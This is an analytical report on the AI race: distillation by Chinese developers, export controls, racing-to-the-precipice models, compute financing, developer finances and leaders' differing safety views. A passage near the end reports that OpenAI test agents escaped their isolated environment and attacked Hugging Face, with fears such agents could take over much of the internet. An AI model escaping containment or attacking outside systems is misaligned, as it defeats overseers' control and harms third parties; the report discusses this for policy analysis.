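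Other evidence confirms that the practice is widespread. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American output. It is harder to tell how much of the Chinese companies' success comes from distillation. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining, so a company that distils still has to pretrain a strong model of its own. It probably saves most on the later stages of training, where good examples of reasoning are valuable and expensive to produce.

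Distillation shortens a lead but can't reverse it, because a rival can copy only models it can already query. The leader can also make copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says Anthropic added new safeguards in October 2026 after reporting large-scale attempts to extract its models' reasoning. As of that month, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its Entity List for distillation. The list restricts American exports to the companies named on it.

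Open weights make copying even easier. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model, train it further and use its output without limit. Open models lag closed ones by four months, so a capability stays exclusive to closed developers for roughly that long. After that, a newcomer can start from the published model and needs compute only for its own improvements.

### Chinese developers and export controls

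Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones differ even more than those for open models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14. Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026), concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". It reports that models from the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence puts the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, ChinaTechNews, 2026).

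These figures can all be right. As the theorem of Fogelson and colleagues implies, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both sides approach the top of a test, even if the lag in months stays the same. The lag in months is more useful to a developer planning its next release. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a factor of 3.8 in effective compute.

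Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The formula above gives a rough estimate of the effect. A Chinese developer whose compute stopped growing, but whose methods still improved 2.83 times a year, would need almost 13 months to close a threefold gap, compared with 5.4 months if its compute grew as well. It would need longer if the best methods help only in large training runs. Moonshot expects a similar slowdown. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic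 chips and the campaign against distillation.

In Fogelson and colleagues' view, chip controls delay restricted developers but don't stop them from reaching any ability that has a natural maximum or becomes dangerous past a fixed threshold. For open-ended abilities, controls can preserve a lasting gap. In either case, they do little to reduce the number of competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, among which the lead keeps changing.

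### A model of the race

The best-known model of how leads affect safety, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates large language models. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

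A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The number μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, skipping them seldom changes who wins.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, the leader has a capability of 1.6 and the runner-up 1.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.8. The runner-up can beat that by lowering its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it almost an even chance of success instead of certain defeat. The leader anticipates this and lowers its safety too. It is secure only at 0.3, where its score is 1.3 and the runner-up can't overtake it even with no precautions, so the leader wins but with a 70% risk of disaster.

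In general, the leader's safety, s, equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If s were greater than lead/e, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake, because its chance of success, s − lead, would be greater than (1 − e)s, the value to it of letting the leader win. In the example, doubling the lead to 0.6 would double the leader's safety to 0.6, and so would halving the enmity.

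Averaging over all possible capabilities, with e = 1 and μ = 2, gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals raises the risk because it shrinks the average lead, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When everyone's capability is known, lowering enmity to e = 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23% for two teams and from 67% to 45% for five.

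Knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Two teams that know nothing about either team's progress each have an even chance of winning, and a small cut to safety improves those odds too little to justify the added risk. A team that knows it has a close rival has much more to gain from cutting corners. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when both μ and enmity are low. But at high enmity, publishing measures of progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss curves in late 2026, could add to the pressure by showing rivals how close they are. Publication might also help rivals agree to slow down, but the model doesn't include such agreements.

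Racing lowers every team's expected payoff. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for this payoff, which at e = 1 is the average safety level divided by the number of teams. Two teams that know each other's capabilities can each expect 0.29. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5, and the more capable team would still win.

### How well the model fits AI developers

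Measured leads are relevant to μ, the importance of capability. At tenfold annual growth, skipping a month of safety testing gains a developer as much as 21% more effective compute. That is small compared with a threefold lead, so a developer that far ahead can be careful and still stay ahead. But when two companies are only a few weeks apart, a month can determine which is first. The pressure to skimp on safety is therefore likely to be strongest among the closest rivals, and the many developers further back matter less than you would expect from how many there are.

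The model has a single prize and a single finish, but developers release new systems every few months and earn money throughout. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a repeated race in which teams share each round's income in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team that is caught earns nothing that round. An unsafe team that works 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival gets 60% of the income instead of 50%. If its chance of being caught is more than one in six, it earns less on average than it would by being careful. Customers and regulators can therefore make care profitable, though a large enough final prize could still outweigh these losses.

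Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead treats the outcome as uncertain. In its model, a leader whose advantage equals the measure of uncertainty wins only 73% of the time. When the outcome is this uncertain and there is a real chance of disaster, both sides can prefer a moratorium out of self-interest alone. OpenAI's two stalled years of pretraining suggest that uncertainty is considerable in practice.

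The race model also assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others', which is less realistic when developers can copy one another. A leader that cuts corners to release a stronger AI system also gives its rivals something better to distil, so it gains less of a lead than the race model implies. A careless developer in fifth place could also cause serious harm, especially with an ability that is dangerous above a fixed threshold, whereas in the race model only the winner can cause a disaster.

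Whether developers act safely may depend on what they expect of each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race between two players who are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 each. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if no disaster follows, so being unsafe is the better choice only if the risk of disaster is below about 52%. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player earns 5.4, and being unsafe is the better choice until the risk reaches 92%. Between these two levels, each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Two developers who agree about the danger could therefore both be safe or both be unsafe, depending on what each expects the other to do.

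## Paying for the next tenfold increase in compute

To keep a lead or catch up, a developer has to keep buying compute, and the cost rises much faster than the models improve. By the original Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. That increase costs a few thousand dollars when the starting point is a tiny experiment, but billions when it is the largest run yet.

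Cheaper chips absorb part of the increase. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and multiplies the cost by six. Starting from the $500 million that the International AI Safety Report gives for a frontier run in early 2026, the next steps look like this:

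| Training compute | Time from now | Cost of the run | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | – | $0.5 billion | 1.00 |
| 10× | 17 months | $3 billion | 0.71 |
| 100× | 34 months | $18 billion | 0.50 |
| 1,000× | 51 months | $110 billion | 0.35 |

The last run would cost about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn in a year. No developer has to commit to it today, but somebody has to order the chips, buildings and power for the run in each row before knowing what the models from the previous row are worth.

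### How fast compute is growing

The estimate of fivefold growth in training compute has a 90% interval of four to six, and Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025. The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

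If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of new chips needed for a single run doubles each year. Developers have sustained this growth partly by training for longer. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs than that make little economic sense, because a developer that waited could start with better chips and methods. Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold growth will require the chips used for a run to have five times as much computing power each year, instead of 3.6 times.

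Developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power, allowing for better chips, has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute by the end of that year. If they start at 20% and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

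After that, they could grow no faster than the whole industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue if spending levelled off, since a constant budget still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

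### From forecast to revenue

Scaling laws help a developer only with the first step of an expansion, which is forecasting a larger model's loss and, less reliably, its abilities. Nobody has a comparable formula for what customers will pay. The developer then has to raise money, order chips, secure power, wait for construction and train the model before it earns anything. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces these steps for Anthropic.

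In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue was then below $9 billion, so most of the money had to come from outside the company. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion, much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

Lenders committed $34.5 billion for the chips to a company created only for this deal. The company buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which will draw more than a gigawatt of power, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans, and the lenders have a claim on the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest group of lenders covered by that promise committed $24 billion and receives 5.75% interest. Lenders without that protection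 receive 8.5%, but they are also last in line for repayment, which accounts for some of the difference. Broadcom's promise therefore saves at most $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion.

Power and buildings need separate loans. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, will rent capacity on Anthropic's behalf at five sites where developers already control power connections and permits, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for new ones. The sites' owners borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

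A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The chip lenders lend the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and are due to have lent some $24 billion by summer 2027. A training run then takes months, and the new model brings in income only after its release. Anthropic will still be paying for these chips in 2031 or 2032.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic, but most of the loans depended on the credit of Broadcom and Google. The large technology companies are also using up their own cash. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026.

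### Longer waits for larger projects

Lead time is the interval between planning an AI project and deploying the model. In an article based on figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to it, because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build:

| Investment in compute | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
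| under $30 million | rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | purchased chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to pay for roughly a tenfold increase in compute, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund more. Funding a thousandfold increase at once would be ruinous if they overestimated the returns. Longer lead times delay each decision, and the delays add up. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If the trend continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would push that back to about 2035.

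The argument applies to a developer's whole stock of compute. A single training run can grow faster than the stock for a year or two by taking a larger share of it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the article elsewhere puts the added lead time at eight months per tenfold increase but says it could be four.

Most evidence since then points against the predicted slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on compute is now growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic's lenders provided more money before seeing returns from the previous round. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest data centre. The date of 2035 therefore looks too late. However, none of this is evidence about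 the bottom row of the table, since a trillion dollars' worth of compute for one developer would probably require new chip factories.

### The bills in late 2026

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in a filing for its stock-market listing, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises them. OpenAI is still private, but reporters obtained the figures it gave investors, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares the two companies.

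| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| The same as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

The adjusted results leave out share-based pay, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Without adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes. The revenue figures also aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

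Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years, so the $70 billion is a better measure of the financial pressure. It slightly exceeds Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

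Forlini (2026) calculates in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. In the third quarter, it earned about $1.70 per dollar, with compute and infrastructure costing almost $10 billion by Epoch AI's count. If most of the $70 billion is for compute, Anthropic will need around $140 billion in revenue over the same 12 months, double its present rate, to return to two dollars per dollar of compute.

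The large technology companies that own most of the data centres are spending even more. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the biggest cloud companies were expected to have nearly $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, and that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

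### Betting on demand two years ahead

Anthropic must pay much of this money even if it uses little of the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June the company had only about $10.8 billion in contracted future business. It has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts.

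Suppose a developer must order its capacity two years ahead, and every dollar of compute supports two dollars of revenue. It forecasts $40 billion of demand a year, which would take $20 billion of compute. Leaving out all other costs, its annual profit depends on how much it orders and how much customers turn out to want:

| Capacity ordered | Demand half the forecast | Demand as forecast | Demand double the forecast |
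|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | +$10 billion | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| $20 billion | 0 | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| $40 billion | −$20 billion | 0 | +$40 billion |

If the developer orders only the $20 billion of capacity its forecast requires and demand doubles, it still makes a $20 billion profit but turns away $40 billion in sales. Ordering $40 billion of capacity is better only if demand is more likely than not to double. If the developer can buy the missing capacity at the last minute for 50% more, its profit when demand doubles rises to $30 billion, and ordering $40 billion in advance is better only if the chance of doubling is above two in three.

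An error of this size is easy to make. When demand triples every year, a delay of less than eight months is enough to leave it at half the forecast.

A $20 billion loss could bankrupt a company with heavy debts, which is a reason to order less than the table suggests. But customers who are turned away may go to a rival for good, and the developer can use idle chips for research.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made this bet differently. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that some companies were "YOLO-ing". Two months later, he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals. Parekh, citing the *New York Times* in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, reports that demand then grew so fast that Amodei thought the company could grow 80-fold in a year. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a developer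 in that position can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

Kim concludes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's Sam Altman was right to order more compute. Third-quarter results give that view only limited support. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of its expensive short-term compute, whereas OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue. Some of OpenAI's loss comes from serving hundreds of millions of nonpaying users, so it is not a clean measure of the cost of ordering early. Still, Anthropic's caution seems to have cost it fairly little so far.

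### Dividing the chips

A developer needs computing capacity for research and serving customers as well as for the main training run, which can take a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run might use 30% of that. At that rate, all of OpenAI's chips together could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run at Epoch AI's last count, in about 11 days. A tenth of them could do it in less than four months.

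Much of the research compute not used for the main training run goes to series of small models of increasing size, trials of new methods, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed runs. Developers rarely disclose how much each takes. Because the main run starts with a modest share of total compute, a developer can expand it faster than the total for a while, but this leaves a smaller share for experiments or customers.

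The split in compute spending between research and customers is a little clearer at Anthropic. Kahn reports that serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, which implies a total compute bill of just under $8 billion. Serving customers therefore made up about 30% of the bill, and research probably made up most of the rest. This is a rough estimate. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is more than the estimated total compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.

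When chips are scarce, the developer has to choose between revenue now and a better model later. In the example above, it could meet unexpected demand by using research chips to serve customers. It would earn more that year, but its next model would come later or be weaker, and a rival with spare chips could use the time to catch up.

### Whether the spending pays

Sceptics see the costs in the table at the start of this section as the main problem. If each tenfold increase in compute costs six times as much as the last, the value of the resulting models has to rise about as steeply. A lower loss does not guarantee that, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5. In card-spending data from companies that use the payments firm Ramp, Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic models in July 2026, against 28% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) thinks this supports the idea that Fable's cost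 has deterred buyers. Price may not be the only reason, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also mentions problems with how long Fable retains customers' data.

Competition makes it harder to charge for model improvements. OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models after corporate customers shifted tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Anthropic's lower prices and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

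Investors are also counting on revenue far above present levels. PitchBook (2026) calculates that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, which is five to seven times the current annual rate. Revenue would have to grow by 50–60% a year for four years, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

The main reply is that earlier revenue forecasts were too low. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "optimistically projected" a combined $85 billion for 2027, but by the third quarter of 2026 they were already earning $108 billion a year at an annualised rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, and that Anthropic's had more than tripled in a single quarter. Anthropic has also spent little of the money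 it raised. Mowshowitz notes that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand.

Supporters also point to efficiency. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance is falling even faster. Developers can therefore afford to offer services that would have lost money a year earlier. But rivals get the same savings, and competition pushes developers to pass many of them on to customers. Usage has also grown faster than costs have fallen, so the total bill keeps rising.

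Revenue growth is the better of these replies because it shows that customers have paid for large improvements in capability. But much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so revenue growth is weaker evidence that customers will pay for another tenfold increase in pretraining. Investors can learn most from comparing revenue with the compute bill. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, while its compute bill rose by more than 70%, from $5.6 billion to almost $10 billion. Expensive short-term contracts account for some of the increase in the bill, and Anthropic expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity. If the bill still grows faster than revenue after that, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

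## Why developers who expect the same progress disagree about safety and governance

Most leaders of frontier developers expect AI to match or exceed human experts at nearly all mental work within a few years. They still disagree about how fast to develop it and what rules should govern it. Some have reversed their views on regulation even though their forecasts hardly changed.

### Anthropic's break with OpenAI

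In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public when Musk later sued the company.

Some of OpenAI's staff came to see OpenAI in much the same way. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela. Two of the others, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led the 2020 scaling-law study. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had shared two beliefs. The first was that models would keep improving as they were given more compute, with almost no end in sight. The second was that scaling alone wasn't enough, because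 compute doesn't give a model its values. OpenAI's leaders held the first belief just as firmly, and had built GPT-3 because of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why he started a rival company. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can make everyone's models safer by publishing its safety methods and giving competitors a reason to copy its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the plan has a built-in conflict, since a company has the most influence when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field.

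Other founders who distrusted the leading developer also started competitors. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he launched xAI, saying he would have preferred a pause but did not think it realistic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each additional competitor makes a disaster more likely.

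### What the leaders expect and want

Amodei bases his forecast on scaling laws more openly than the others do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) expected "powerful AI", a collective of super-geniuses, to arrive soon, and thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation unaided. The risks he listed included AI systems with their own goals, terrorists with biological weapons, and governments that use AI to make their rule permanent. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

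By June, Amodei had followed it with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he argues that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". He describes these laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive ability, though the fitted laws predict only loss.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the Guardian in December 2025 that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their successors. OpenAI's Altman and Jakub Pachocki had announced similar dates that October, aiming for an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has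 been "surprisingly slow"*. Five months later, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that he had not expected this so soon.

Forecasts elsewhere differ by a few years. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave even odds of human-level general intelligence by the end of the decade and thought it might take one or two breakthroughs besides scale. Musk said there that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the summer of 2025 that superintelligence was in sight. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that general intelligence might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes.

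| | Main worry | Preferred rules | Preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Kaplan (Anthropic) | losing control of AI; misuse; dictatorships with powerful AI | binding safety tests; tighter chip export controls | slower, without a general pause |
| Altman and Pachocki (OpenAI) | AI so far ahead of people that they lose control of the future | common standards and limits for all developers; cooperation with China | onward, below a limit that rises over time |
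| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | misuse; losing control of autonomous systems | an international research centre and an inspectorate | slower, if everyone else agrees |
| Musk (xAI) | AI that its developers have trained to be untruthful | a public referee for the industry | would have liked a pause, but builds fast |
| Wang (Meta) | conflict between states over superintelligence | deterrence between states; people stay in charge | fast |
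| Liang (DeepSeek) | China's dependence on foreign chips and ideas | few stated; publishes models openly | fast |

Wang's row draws mainly on *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in 2025, before he joined Meta. The three expected rivals to sabotage any state that tried to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. Axios reported in November 2026 that Wang had also spoken in favor of keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI.

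DeepSeek has no single view of AI's dangers. Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, said at a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, because it could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years.

### Why a forecast doesn't settle the policy

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Although they agreed about both the progress to expect and its danger, their companies continued to compete.

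A hypothetical example shows how they could all have been acting sensibly. Suppose a leading developer can train its next model now, with a 12% risk of catastrophe, or do six months of safety work first, which would cut the risk to 10%. There is a 50% chance that a rival will overtake it in those six months. If the rival's model would carry a 20% risk, the average risk after a delay is 15%, so the developer should train now. If the rival's model would carry a 12% risk, the average falls to 11%, so the developer should wait.

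In general, delay reduces the overall risk if

r > p × x

Here r is the risk that the delay removes, p is the chance of being overtaken, and x is the extra risk from the rival's model compared with the leader's model after the delay. In the example, r is 2 percentage points and x is either 10 or 2. Varying p as well gives these totals, to compare with the 12% risk of going on:

| Chance of being overtaken | Risk after delay if x is 2 points | Risk after delay if x is 10 points |
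|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 11% |
| 50% | 11% | 15% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 19% |

Delay always helps if the rival is only slightly worse, but if the rival is much worse, delay helps only while the chance of being overtaken is below 20%. This doesn't depend on how fast AI will improve, so two people with the same forecast can reach opposite conclusions about delay because they disagree about the rival.

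The formula leaves out what people lose by waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Someone who shares that hope will accept a delay only if it removes more risk than someone without that hope would require.

### How much a delay would achieve

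The value of r depends mostly on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make a model reliably pursue what its developers intend. Anthropic left this open in a March 2023 statement, which described scenarios ranging from easy to practically impossible. Delay is most valuable between these extremes. If alignment is easy, there is little risk for six more months to remove, and if it is nearly impossible, six months will not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the second view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AI to become as powerful as Amodei expects, but they want governments to stop its development altogether.

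Amodei's own change of mind was partly about r. He says the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares using them to study the alignment of powerful AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

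Amodei also thinks the danger has grown. AI began to speed up its own development around the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The attack did little harm, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. In September he called on the industry to slow down, and Axios reported that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him.

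In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The criticism is fair, because the case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on that assumption. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it. Kaplan draws a narrower conclusion that needs less optimism. He writes that uncertainty about alignment is reason enough to rule out letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

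Altman and Greg Brockman raised a different worry on 30 November 2026 when they rejected the industry's assumption that AI is safe once it is well aligned, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). If they are right, progress in alignment can't remove all of the risk, however long developers wait. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman says the limits can rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

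Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point as long as the limits aren't numerical, because a company that thinks progress is imperative could raise them whenever it was ready to exceed them. Pachocki's proposal to base common limits on loss would at least give outsiders something to check.

### What rivals would do

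Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". In his January essay, he argued that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thinks both p and x in the formula are large.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its strongest models. 凤凰网 quotes the company as later saying that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep the same standards. At a staff meeting that month, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause together with rivals. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue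 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought agreement might be difficult.

Yet rivals don't always go ahead. On 30 November, about five hours before OpenAI called for limits, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies had voluntarily slowed down within a few months of each other. The belief that rivals will never wait is partly self-fulfilling, because a company that holds it won't wait either. Public commitments and outside checks can therefore change the answer by lowering p for everyone at once.

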